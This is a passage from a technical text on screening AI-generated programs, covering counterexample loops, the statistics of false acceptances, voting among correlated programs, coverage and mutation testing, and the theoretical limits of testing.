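The finite bound can be very large, since some sketches have more than 2³⁰⁰ possible completions, but Solar-Lezama found that the loop usually finishes far sooner. Across 30 test problems, the number of rounds grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of distinct candidates. The fitted line predicts about 22 rounds for 2³⁰⁰ candidates, though the fit was only moderately good (R² of about 0.67). One problem needed as many rounds as there were inputs, because the task was to build a complete lookup table for adding two small numbers and each input revealed only one entry.

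These results may not carry over to whole programs written by a language model. A sketch already contains the programmer's strategy, so a few difficult test cases may be enough to determine the missing details. The termination argument also holds only if the generator never repeats a rejected candidate.

In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write controllers from formal specifications. They checked each attempt with a verifier and repeated the same prompt after every failure, without showing the model any counterexamples. The model often wrote the same wrong controller again. In the better of two output formats, it solved 50 of 433 tasks within ten minutes each, one of them after 135 attempts. A conventional synthesis tool, ltlsynt, produced solutions for 396. The experiment had no version with feedback, so it doesn't show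 how much counterexamples would have helped.

### The teaching-dimension bound

The number of examples that such a loop needs also has a theoretical lower limit. Suppose the specification allows exactly one behaviour, so every program in the class that behaves differently is wrong. A *teaching sequence* for a program *c* is a list of inputs with their correct outcomes that *c* satisfies and no other program in the class does. In other words, it is a separating test set in which *c* is the only correct candidate. The *teaching dimension* of a class 𝒞 is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever program needs the most examples:

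TD(𝒞) = max over *c* in 𝒞 of (min over teaching sequences *τ* for *c* of |*τ*|).

The teaching dimension depends on how the programs differ as well as on how many there are. If each controller in a class runs the motor up to some whole-number temperature limit between 0 and 200 °C and stops it above that, two inputs are enough to identify any of them: the limit itself, where the motor must run, and one degree higher, where it must stop. But if a class has one basic program and *n* variants, each of which differs from it on a different single input, a tester needs all *n* inputs to identify the basic program. This is the worst case, because the teaching dimension can never exceed the number of programs minus one.

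Jha and Seshia state that a counterexample loop needs at least TD(𝒞) examples to be able to identify every target in the class 𝒞. If fewer were always enough, every target would have a teaching sequence shorter than TD(𝒞), which contradicts the definition of TD(𝒞).

The proof assumes that the examples alone identify the target, but a verifier can end the loop sooner. In the class with *n* variants, the system can propose the basic program first. If that is the target, the verifier accepts it immediately. If the target is a variant, the only possible counterexample is the input on which it differs from the basic program, and this input identifies the variant. The loop therefore needs at most one counterexample, although the teaching dimension is *n*. A team with a fixed test set and no verifier still needs at least TD(𝒞) inputs for the hardest target.

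### Counterexamples for a language model

In the motor example, a better counterexample saved a round. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models also benefit from better counterexamples. The models had to work out a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes a set of strings, from examples of strings inside and outside the set.

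Regular expressions are a convenient test because an algorithm can decide whether two of them describe the same strings. The verifier is therefore complete, meaning that if it finds no difference between the model's expression and the target, none exists. If it does find a difference, it returns strings on which the two disagree, and the model generates another expression.

An ordinary counterexample is one string, such as `S2#run`. If any digit in the second position would expose the same mistake, the verifier can return `S[0-9]#run`, which stands for ten strings. Liu and colleagues call this a *clustered counterexample*. To build one, the verifier constructs a machine that accepts exactly the strings on which the two expressions disagree. It then merges characters that lead from one state to the same next state, and follows a path without loops to an accepting state.

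The table gives the percentage of expressions that the model recovered with each kind of counterexample. The simple expressions use an alphabet of three letters, while the extended ones are closer to what programmers write. Depth is the number of nested levels of repetition.

| Counterexamples | Simple, depth 1 | Simple, depth 2 | Simple, depth 3 | Extended, depth 1 | Extended, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
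| Single strings | 90.5 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 |
| Clustered | 100.0 | 85.7 | 76.2 | 81.0 | 77.8 |

Clusters did better than single strings in every column. The largest gain was at depth 2 on the simple set, from 10 to 18 of 21 expressions, with one run each. The smaller gains could easily be noise. A cluster also contains more information, so the comparison doesn't show whether the grouping helped or the model benefited from seeing more cases.

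In the study, the model recovered 3.2% of the hardest simple expressions from randomly chosen labelled strings and 23.8% from clustered counterexamples. Success rose to 38.1% when the model was also asked to reflect on its previous mistakes and a repair step sent back any expression with invalid syntax or a wrong answer on an earlier example.

The repair step was necessary because the model sometimes generated expressions that contradicted counterexamples already in its prompt. A conventional synthesizer can't generate an expression that contradicts the counterexamples it has been given. Without the repair step, success at depth 2 fell from 85.7% to 66.7%.

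Liu and colleagues also tried generating ten expressions per round and keeping the one that best fitted the examples so far. This did no better than generating one. Extra candidates may not help much if they all result from the same misunderstanding.

These results come from gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from 2025. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting recovered 71.4% of the simple depth-2 expressions from random strings and 95.2% with the full method, so a stronger model had less to gain from the method. On the hardest set, GPT-5.4 reached 85.7% with the full method.

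### When the search finds nothing

A complete verifier gives a definite answer for every input the specification covers. Most searches for counterexamples are bounded, meaning they stop after some number of inputs, steps or minutes. If a bounded search finds nothing, there may still be a counterexample that it didn't reach.

Even the original synthesis tools often checked programs only on a bounded range of inputs. For most tasks with whole numbers, Solar-Lezama's verifier covered only inputs from 0 to 8. The resulting programs were also correct outside that range, but someone had to confirm this by hand. For tasks on fixed-length bit strings, however, the verifier could cover every possible input.

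A verifier may also run out of time. In Egolf and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 produced 361 controllers in one format. The verifier passed 229, found errors in 91, and reached no verdict on the other 41, even with a fresh ten minutes for each. Egolf and colleagues did not count these 41 as solved. A safety screen should not pass such candidates either, because being too complicated to check in time does not make a program safer.

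For large existing software, the usual substitute for a verifier is a person or program that tries to break each candidate. P2PATCH, a system built by Iranmanesh and colleagues, does this with AI agents. One agent, the exploiter, receives a description of a known vulnerability and writes an exploit that demonstrates it. Another, the patcher, changes the program until the exploit fails. The exploiter then looks for a different way to trigger the same vulnerability in the patched program. Every new exploit that works becomes a permanent test, and the loop continues for up to four rounds.

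A separate script runs all the exploits and decides the results, so neither agent judges its own work. The script also reverses any changes the exploiter makes to weaken the program and any changes the patcher makes to the exploits, since the patcher could otherwise pass by deleting them.

Iranmanesh and colleagues ran the system on 101 known vulnerabilities, 60 in Java projects and 41 in C or C++ projects, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both agents. In 41 runs (41%), the exploiter found a new exploit after the patch had blocked the original one. Ordinary validation against the original exploit would have accepted all 41 patches. The script rejected exact repeats, but no automatic check tested whether the new exploits differed in substance, so 41% is an upper limit on how often the exploiter found a distinct one. With models from three other companies, the figure ranged from 31% to 47%.

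Finding one new exploit didn't make the next search less likely to succeed:

| Round | Patches attacked | Share with a new exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41% |
| 2 | 41 | 37% |
| 3 | 15 | 53% |
| 4 | 8 | 50% |

The later percentages come from very few runs and cover only patches that had already failed at least once. Still, four runs found a new exploit in the final round, so those searches stopped because they reached the limit, and there were probably more exploits to find.

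People wrote separate exploits, which neither agent saw, to test the final patches. The main set contained attacks that the project's official fix blocks. A single repair attempt with no exploit to work from blocked 78.1% of these on average, and the full system blocked 84.7%. Giving the patcher the first exploit added 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The repeated attacks added 3.8 points and didn't lower the score for any vulnerability.

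For 40 of the vulnerabilities, other exploits also still worked after the official fix. For these vulnerabilities, the average rose from 42.1% to 62.5%, and about three-quarters of the gain came from the repeated attacks. The full system cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt. This seems modest for a patch to widely used software, though it would add up over thousands of candidates.

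The final patch blocked every exploit in the main held-out set for 76 of the 101 vulnerabilities, up from 65 with a single attempt. In three of the remaining 25 cases, the system produced no acceptable patch. In the other 22, the accepted patch had blocked every exploit the loop had collected, and the loop had either reached its limit or found no more exploits.

In one Java project, the first exploit led the patcher to fix only one of several routes to the vulnerability. The exploiter then failed to bypass the patch, so the loop ended without a new counterexample. A single repair attempt based only on the written description had fixed more of the routes.

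## How false acceptances grow with the number of candidates

The more candidates a screen judges, the more likely it is that at least one faulty candidate passes by luck. If the tests are random inputs, a short calculation gives the number of tests needed.

### The chance that one faulty candidate passes

A candidate's *failure rate* ε is the probability that it fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution, such as the archives that an extractor's users normally unpack. If a tester draws *k* inputs independently from that distribution, the candidate passes each one with probability 1 − ε, so it passes them all with probability

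(1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ exp(−ε*k*).

A candidate that fails on one in a thousand inputs has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests and a 1% chance of passing about 4,600.

Setting the same formula, (1 − ε)ᵏ, to 0.05 gives ε ≈ 3/*k*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A candidate with a failure rate above 3/*k* therefore has less than a 5% chance of *k* clean runs. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The probability that a candidate with *k* clean runs has a failure rate below 3/*k* also depends on how common faulty candidates were before the tests, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

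In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked coding agents to write 69 programs from one specification, each with a different combination of agent software, model and programming language. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They compared the programs with a reference program on 200 random inputs, and 48 passed. Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 never produced the required program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and only four produced one that gave a wrong answer.

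The 48 survivors then ran on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed and 21 did. The worst failed 10,469 times, a rate of about 1%, which is below the 1.5% upper bound that the rule of three gives after 200 clean runs. It had a 12% chance of passing the first screen. Most of the other faulty programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times. A program that fails 400 times in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 tests, so the first screen mainly checked that the programs worked at all.

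### Covering the whole pool

Now suppose that *N* candidates exist before anyone draws the tests. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which is known as the *union bound*. Each candidate with a failure rate of at least ε passes with probability at most exp(−ε*k*), so the chance that the screen accepts any such candidate is at most *N* exp(−ε*k*). This is no more than a chosen limit δ if

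*k* ≥ ln(*N*/δ) / ε.

The table gives the number of tests for δ = 0.01, meaning a 1% chance of accepting even one candidate that fails this often.

| Candidates | ε = 0.001 | ε = one in a million | ε = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,606 | 4.6 million | 4.6 billion |
| 10,000 | 13,816 | 13.8 million | 13.8 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 18,421 | 18.4 million | 18.4 billion |

Screening 10,000 candidates instead of one only triples the number of tests each candidate needs, but detecting a fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests. At a thousand tests a second, running 13.8 billion tests on a single candidate would take about 160 days. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't measure the reliability of life-critical software.

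The table shows the number of tests per candidate, so screening 10,000 candidates with 13,816 tests each could take 138 million runs. The actual number is usually much smaller because the screen can drop a candidate at its first failure, which comes after 1,000 runs on average if ε is 0.001.

The union bound doesn't require the candidates' faults to be independent, so it holds even if every candidate has the same fault, and a developer can run the same tests on the whole pool. However, the rule of three gives a weaker bound when the developer picks a survivor from a large pool. To cover 10,000 candidates at the same 5% level, the bound has to rise from 3/*k* to about 12/*k*.

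The bound also allows faulty candidates to survive if they fail rarely enough. A candidate that fails on one in 100,000 inputs has an 87% chance of passing all 13,816 tests. Under a specification that allows no failures, accepting that candidate is still a false acceptance.

The tests must be independent of the candidates, so the candidates have to exist before anyone draws the tests. A program that stores the right answers to the test inputs always passes, whatever its failure rate, and repeatedly revising a program against the same tests can have a similar effect.

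The test distribution must also resemble actual use. If no input is more than *c* times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most *c* times the failure rate in testing. For example, suppose a candidate fails on all encrypted archives and nothing else. If these make up 0.1% of test inputs but 2% of real ones, its failure rate is 20 times as high in use as in testing. If an attacker chooses the inputs, no value of *c* is large enough, because the attacker can send a failing input every time.

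### How many accepted candidates are correct

Developers usually want to know how likely an accepted candidate is to be correct, and the union bound doesn't answer this directly. If a pool has *C* correct candidates and *F* faulty ones, each with failure rate ε, the expected number of faulty survivors is *F*(1 − ε)ᵏ, and the share of survivors that are correct is roughly

*C* / (*C* + *F*(1 − ε)ᵏ).

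The table applies this to a pool of 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are correct and 9,900 fail on one input in a thousand.

| Tests | Expected faulty survivors | Share of survivors that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 3,640 | 2.7% |
| 5,000 | 67 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 99.6% |

A thousand tests may sound thorough, but more than 97% of the candidates that pass them are faulty.

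Generating more candidates of the same quality doesn't change these percentages, because the numbers of correct and faulty survivors grow by the same factor. A better generator raises the share of survivors that are correct. If half of the 10,000 candidates were correct, that share would be 73% after the same 1,000 tests.

Real pools contain a mixture of failure rates, so a screen can reject most candidates early and still provide very little evidence about the rest. Orlanski and colleagues found that most wrong programs in their experiments failed on almost any test. Suppose that 9,000 of the 9,900 faulty candidates fail on half of all inputs, while the other 900 fail on one in 10,000. Ten tests reject about 90% of the pool, removing all but about nine of the first group and almost none of the second. About 10% of the survivors are then correct, and another thousand tests raise this only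 to about 11%.

### Generating until something passes

A system can keep generating programs until one passes, instead of screening a fixed pool. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that if the tests sometimes accept wrong programs, extra attempts can raise a model's accuracy only up to a limit. A cheap, weak model may therefore not match a strong one, however many attempts it gets.

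Let *r* be the probability that a generated program is correct and *a* the probability that a wrong program passes. If correct programs always pass, the first program to pass is correct with probability

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, without making a passing program more likely to be correct.

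Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple model with values based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of the tasks are easy, with an 87% chance that an attempt is correct, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. A wrong program passes the tests 25% of the time. These values give the following results, as percentages of tasks:

| Attempts allowed | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing passes |
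|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 33.1 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 18.4 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| Unlimited | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 |

From the third attempt on, each attempt adds more wrong acceptances than correct ones. The system solves most easy tasks straight away, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where most passing programs are wrong. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. It should stop after one if the harm is four times the benefit, and make no attempts if the harm is ten times the benefit.

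Stroebl and colleagues screened programs with the original HumanEval tests, then used the much larger HumanEval+ test set to decide which were correct. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the first tests and fail the second. For several models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unscreened attempt by GPT-4o, so these models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy with any number of attempts. When the harm of a false acceptance was set at four times the benefit of a correct program, five attempts or fewer were best for each of the four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted.

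The ceiling varies by model. False acceptances rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, so for these models many more attempts could be worthwhile if errors did little harm. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Better tests raise the ceiling considerably. If wrong programs passed 1% of the time instead of 25%, the share of accepted programs that are correct on hard tasks would rise from 37% to 94%. The experiments used small exercises and models from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are dated, but the formula applies to any generator with a fixed chance of success.

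### When wrong patches outnumber correct ones

Researchers in automatic program repair encountered this problem before language models wrote patches. They call a patch that passes the available tests a *plausible patch*, whether or not it is correct. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two repair tools, SPR and Prophet, that make mechanical edits such as adding a condition to an `if` statement. They examined 24 real defects that the tools' edits could fix correctly, and recorded every plausible patch each tool found in 12 hours.

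In its standard configuration, SPR found 2,558 plausible patches for the 11 defects outside the PHP interpreter, and only eight were correct. For the 13 PHP defects, it found 197, of which 15 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to the number of tests. PHP had 8,471, more than ten times as many as any other program in the study.

Letting the tools try more kinds of edit made the results worse. With Prophet's standard settings, a correct patch was available for 19 defects, and the first plausible patch was correct for 15 of them. With the widest settings, a correct patch was available for all 24, but the first plausible patch was correct for only six. For 11 defects a wrong patch passed first, and for the other seven Prophet found no plausible patch before time ran out.

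Later evidence for tools of this kind is similar. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of 1,988 plausible patches from the repair tool PraPR, of which 83 were correct. They also caution that Long and Rinard's ratios are specific to the tools studied.

Language models generate a much larger share of correct candidates. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems. Three basic tests rejected 40.8% of the solutions. Another 40.2% passed the full test set, and the remaining 19.0% passed the three basic tests but failed later ones. About a third of the solutions that passed the basic tests were therefore wrong, compared with more than 99% of SPR's plausible patches outside PHP. The team excluded problems that were very easy or very hard for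 the models, so the proportion could be quite different on other tasks.

### Voting among the survivors

If several candidates survive, a system can run them all on the same input and use the most common output, a method called *N-version programming*. Suppose three programs each fail on a fraction ε = 0.001 of inputs. If their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3ε² of inputs, or three in a million, but if all three have the same fault, the vote still fails on one in a thousand.

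If faulty programs fail independently, voting could work even when nearly every program in the pool is faulty. Of the 3,640 faulty survivors in the earlier example, only about four would fail on a typical input, so the majority would almost always be right. But if the faulty programs share one misunderstanding of the task, they would outvote the 100 correct programs on the inputs where that misunderstanding leads to a wrong answer.

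In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately by 27 university students would fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In their missile-interceptor study, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents and the original specification. At least two of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, whereas independence predicts about 115. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and many of these pairs differed in programming language or agent.

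Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two parts of the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05.

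Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input *x*. Two separately written programs both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)², and the average of θ² over all inputs equals the square of θ's average plus its variance. Joint failures are therefore more common than they would be if failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard. For example, if half of all programs fail on a difficult 1% of inputs and none fail elsewhere, the average failure rate is 0.5%. If failures were independent, we would expect 25 joint failures per million inputs, but there are 2,500.

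Majority voting still reduced failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment, from an average of 387 inputs per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. A good part of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which caused more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs per million.

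Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given. When the programs all came from the same model, this fell to 27% for groups of three and 24% for groups of five. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs were also more likely to fail together on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are often what a safety screen most needs to get right.

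It is less clear whether better models will make voting more reliable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming study, however, stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. The first study measured whether models gave the same wrong answer, while the second measured whether they failed the same tests. The second seems more relevant to screening because it tested programs, but it covered only 12 models and contest problems.

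A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting has no way to identify which one. Including weaker models probably caused some of the shortfall.

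For a safety screen, disagreement between candidates may be more useful than the majority answer. If the specification allows only one output and two candidates give different ones, at least one is wrong, so a person or a slower oracle can examine that input. In Ron and colleagues' pool, comparing all 48 programs would have revealed every failure on the million inputs, because 27 of the programs were right every time. If all 48 had made the circle mistake, comparing them would not have revealed it, because they would have agreed on the wrong answer.

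## What a fixed set of inputs can miss, and when it misses nothing

Running more random tests makes a faulty candidate less likely to pass by luck. But a particular set of inputs can miss some faults however often it is rerun, and the usual measures of a test set may not reveal that it misses them. For a few restricted kinds of program, though, a finite set of inputs catches every possible fault.

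### How a test exposes a fault

Controller D from the earlier table should stop the motor if the guard is open or the temperature is above 90 °C, but it has the wrong limit. Its only decision is `if guard_open or temperature > 100`, followed by a line that stops the motor. A test exposes the mistake only if four things happen:

1. The run reaches the faulty code. Every run of this program does.
2. The faulty code produces a wrong value. At 20 °C and 120 °C the comparison gives the right answer, so only temperatures above 90 °C and up to 100 °C make a difference.
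3. The wrong value changes the outcome. At 95 °C with the guard open, the comparison is wrong but the motor stops anyway.
4. The oracle detects the wrong outcome. At 95 °C with the guard closed, the motor runs when it shouldn't, but a crash detector would report nothing.

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, describes several attempts to predict which inputs will make an error show up in the output. One of these, by Zeil, looks for errors that tests along a given route through a program can't reveal. Suppose a program can reach a comparison by two routes, one of which is open only when the variable `mode` equals 2. Tests that take this route can't reveal that the comparison uses `mode` where it should use the number 2.

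### Line, branch and condition coverage

Testers don't know where the faults are, so they often measure *coverage*, the share of some countable feature of the program that the tests exercise. The table shows three common measures, each with a test set that achieves 100% on controller D.

| Measure | What the tests must do | Enough for controller D | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | Run every line | Guard open, 20 °C | What happens when the program skips a line |
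| Branch coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | The same, plus guard closed, 20 °C | Which condition decided the outcome |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can change the decision while the others stay the same | The same, plus guard closed, 120 °C | Which values made a condition true or false |

D passes all three tests. Aviation certification requires MC/DC for the most critical flight software, partly because it is much stricter than branch coverage but still needs a manageable number of tests. A decision with ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination of true and false would take 1,024. But no measure in the table requires a test at a temperature between 90 °C and 100 °C.

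*Path coverage* requires a test for every route through the program from start to finish. This is usually impossible, since a loop that makes one two-way choice in each of 20 rounds already has over a million routes, and a loop without a fixed limit can have infinitely many. Path coverage may not help even when it is possible, as with D, which has only two routes, both already taken by the two branch-coverage tests.

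Coverage also doesn't detect missing code. Controller C stops the motor only if the guard is open, so the two tests at 20 °C give it full MC/DC. The correct controller, A, doesn't reach full MC/DC on the same tests because they never make its temperature condition true. A screen that ranked candidates by coverage would therefore rank C, which has no temperature check, above A.

A high coverage percentage may also mean little if the oracle is weak. Wu and colleagues point out that a test can run a changed line without checking the behaviour it affects. A script that calls every function and ignores the results could achieve full line coverage. A low percentage is also hard to interpret, because some lines may be unreachable, and no algorithm can identify all such lines in every program.

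The 2016 extractor is a realistic example. Its check is a single comparison. Testing it with one ordinary file and one parent path gives full line, branch and MC/DC coverage of the check but doesn't expose the sibling-directory fault.

### Mutation score

*Mutation testing* measures whether a test set can detect small changes to a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as `and` in place of `or`. The tests *kill* a mutant if its output differs from the original program's output on at least one of them. Some mutants are equivalent to the original, meaning that they behave the same on every input, so the score leaves them out:

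mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Suppose a tool changes the limit in controller D from 100 to 90, which happens to produce the correct program. The three MC/DC tests give the same results for both versions, so the mutant survives. This gives the tester a reason, which coverage did not, to add an input at 95 °C with the guard closed. The two versions give different results on this input, and the oracle shows that the original is faulty.

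A perfect mutation score supports a limited guarantee. If every input has exactly one correct output, and the program passes tests that kill all its non-equivalent mutants, then none of those mutants is correct. So if the correct program is either the original or one of its mutants, the original must be correct. Zhu and colleagues call this local correctness.

The condition is strong. Mutation testing relies on the *competent programmer hypothesis*, that programmers write programs close to correct ones. AI-generated candidates may not be that close. For example, changing a single symbol would probably not fix the circle mistake in Ron and colleagues' missile-interceptor study.

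Mutation testing also assumes that tests that catch simple faults will usually catch complex ones. Offutt found that tests designed to kill mutants with one change were also very good at killing mutants with two. Zhu and colleagues caution that the relationship between double mutants and complex real faults is still unclear. Controller H is a small counterexample. The six faulty controllers in the original table are in effect mutants of A, but the three inputs that kill all six don't catch H.

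Mutation testing can take a lot of work, because the number of mutants grows roughly with the square of the number of lines. In one experiment, an average of 8.8% of mutants were equivalent to the original, and people often have to identify these by hand. Offutt and colleagues reduced the work by leaving out the six types of change that produced the most mutants. This removed about 61% of the mutants, and tests that killed all the others still killed 99.7% of the full set. The experiment used ten small programs. Screening thousands of candidates this way would still take a lot of work, since each candidate has its own mutants.

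### An overflow that small arrays miss

A binary search finds a number in a sorted array by checking the middle element, discarding the half that can't contain the number, and repeating. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a fault in the version he wrote for Java's standard library, which went unreported for about nine years. It is in the line that finds the middle:

`int mid = (low + high) / 2;`

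Here `low` and `high` are the first and last positions still being searched. Java's `int` type holds whole numbers up to 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the sum of `low` and `high` is larger, it wraps round to a negative number. The program then tries to read an element at a negative position, and Java throws an exception.

Two searches of the array 10, 20, 30 are enough for full branch coverage. A search for 20 finds it immediately. A search for 25 moves right, then left, then leaves the loop without finding anything. Each decision in the code contains only one condition, so these searches also achieve full MC/DC.

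Bloch says the fault can occur in arrays of about 2³⁰ elements or more, roughly a billion. The smallest array that can trigger it has 2³⁰ + 1 elements, and a search of that array fails only if it reaches the last position, where `low` and `high` are both 2³⁰. With 1.5 billion elements, however, any search that continues into the upper half fails at its second step, because `low` is 750,000,000 and `high` is 1,499,999,999.

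Even a crash detector would catch the exception. The faulty line runs in every search of a non-empty array, but it never computes a wrong value on small arrays. Bloch's repair, `(low + high) >>> 1`, gives the same results as the original on those arrays, so if a mutation tool generated it, a tester might well label it equivalent.

A program that works on all small inputs can still fail on large ones, though testers often assume it won't. One version of this assumption, the *regularity hypothesis*, says that if a program satisfies an equation on all data up to some complexity *k*, it satisfies the equation on all data. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody can prove this in general, and that there is no way to determine *k*. For the binary search, *k* would have to be over a billion elements. A published proof of the same algorithm also missed the fault.

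A tester who suspects an overflow can look for it using less memory by running the same code with 8-bit integers, which go up to 127. The code would then fail on an array of 65 elements. An ordinary test would need more than four gigabytes of memory just to hold an array of `int` values large enough to fail.

### Why there is no general recipe

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart asked when a successful test could prove a program correct. They considered rules for choosing test sets, such as "run every line", and defined two properties:

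- A rule is *reliable* for a program if all the test sets it allows give the same verdict, so that either they all pass or they all fail.
- A rule is *valid* for a program if, whenever the program is wrong, at least one of the test sets it allows fails.

If a rule is both valid and reliable, passing a single test set that the rule allows proves that a program is correct. A wrong program would fail at least one allowed test set because the rule is valid, and would therefore fail all of them because the rule is reliable.

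Each property is easy to achieve alone. For the 2016 extractor, the rule "test any one archive" is valid because one of the archives exposes the fault, but it is unreliable because most don't. The rule "test only `subdir/normal.txt`" is reliable because it allows only one test set, but it isn't valid. Weyuker and Ostrand later pointed out that every rule has at least one of these properties for any given program, because an unreliable rule has some test sets that fail, and one failing test set is enough to make a rule valid.

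Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule has both properties for every program. The following argument shows why.

No procedure can read any given candidate program and always produce a finite test set that the candidate passes only if it is correct. To see why, suppose such a procedure existed. For any program *M* that needs no input, we can write a candidate that receives a whole number *k*, runs *M* for *k* steps, and returns 1 if *M* has stopped by then or 0 if it hasn't. If the specification says that the candidate must never return 1, the candidate is correct exactly when *M* runs forever. Running the candidate on the procedure's test set would then reveal whether *M* ever stops, but Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

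Each candidate has a suitable test set, but no general method can find one for every candidate. If *M* stops after 5,000 steps, the input 5,000 exposes the violation. If *M* never stops, the candidate is correct and any test set is suitable.

### A hundred thousand years of testing

Some safety requirements also call for failure rates that are too low to measure. If a control system fails at a rate of once per billion hours, a tester running one copy would wait an average of about 114,000 years to see a failure. By the rule of three, the tester would need about three billion hours without a failure to rule out a higher rate at the 5% level.

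Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, analyze a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system under test and 114 years with 10,000. They considered testing more than ten copies unrealistic because fault-tolerant systems were so expensive.

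Simulation removes much of that expense. A million simulated controllers running in real time could complete a billion hours in about six weeks. But at ten inputs per second, a typical rate for flight control, the oracle would have to check 36 trillion results. The simulator would also have to produce once-in-a-billion-hours situations at about their real frequency, which would be hard to verify.

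Another approach is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one of them, the failure rate per input dropped from 0.98 after developers removed one bug to about 0.0008 after they removed six. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the ten-hour requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

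Programs that rarely receive inputs are easier to test. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing a program that just meets the ten-hour requirement would produce a failure after only about 16 months, on average. For most other software, Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

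### Estimating what the tests haven't seen

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs while watching for crashes and other signs of faults. If a week of fuzzing finds no faults, how likely is the next input to reveal one?

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies a method that ecologists use to study species. A survey of insects in a rainforest never finds every species, but the number of species that appear only once gives an idea of how many are still missing. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to one insect, and its species could be the path that the input takes through the program. If *n* inputs have produced *f*₁ paths that appeared exactly once, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input takes a new path is

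*f*₁ / *n*.

To see why, suppose one of the *n* inputs is removed at random. It is like the next input after a slightly shorter campaign. Its path is missing from the remaining inputs only if that path appeared once, which is true for *f*₁ of the *n* inputs. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains that Turing and Good used such estimates in breaking German naval codes during the Second World War.

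If a crash would count as a new species, the next input is no more likely to cause the first crash than to produce a new species. Suppose a million inputs have caused no crash, and 20 paths have each appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the limit on the chance of a crash is then 20 in a million. If the fuzzer draws every input independently from the same distribution, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of three in a million at the 5% level. The Good-Turing estimate is perhaps more useful for planning, because it shows whether inputs are still producing new behaviour.

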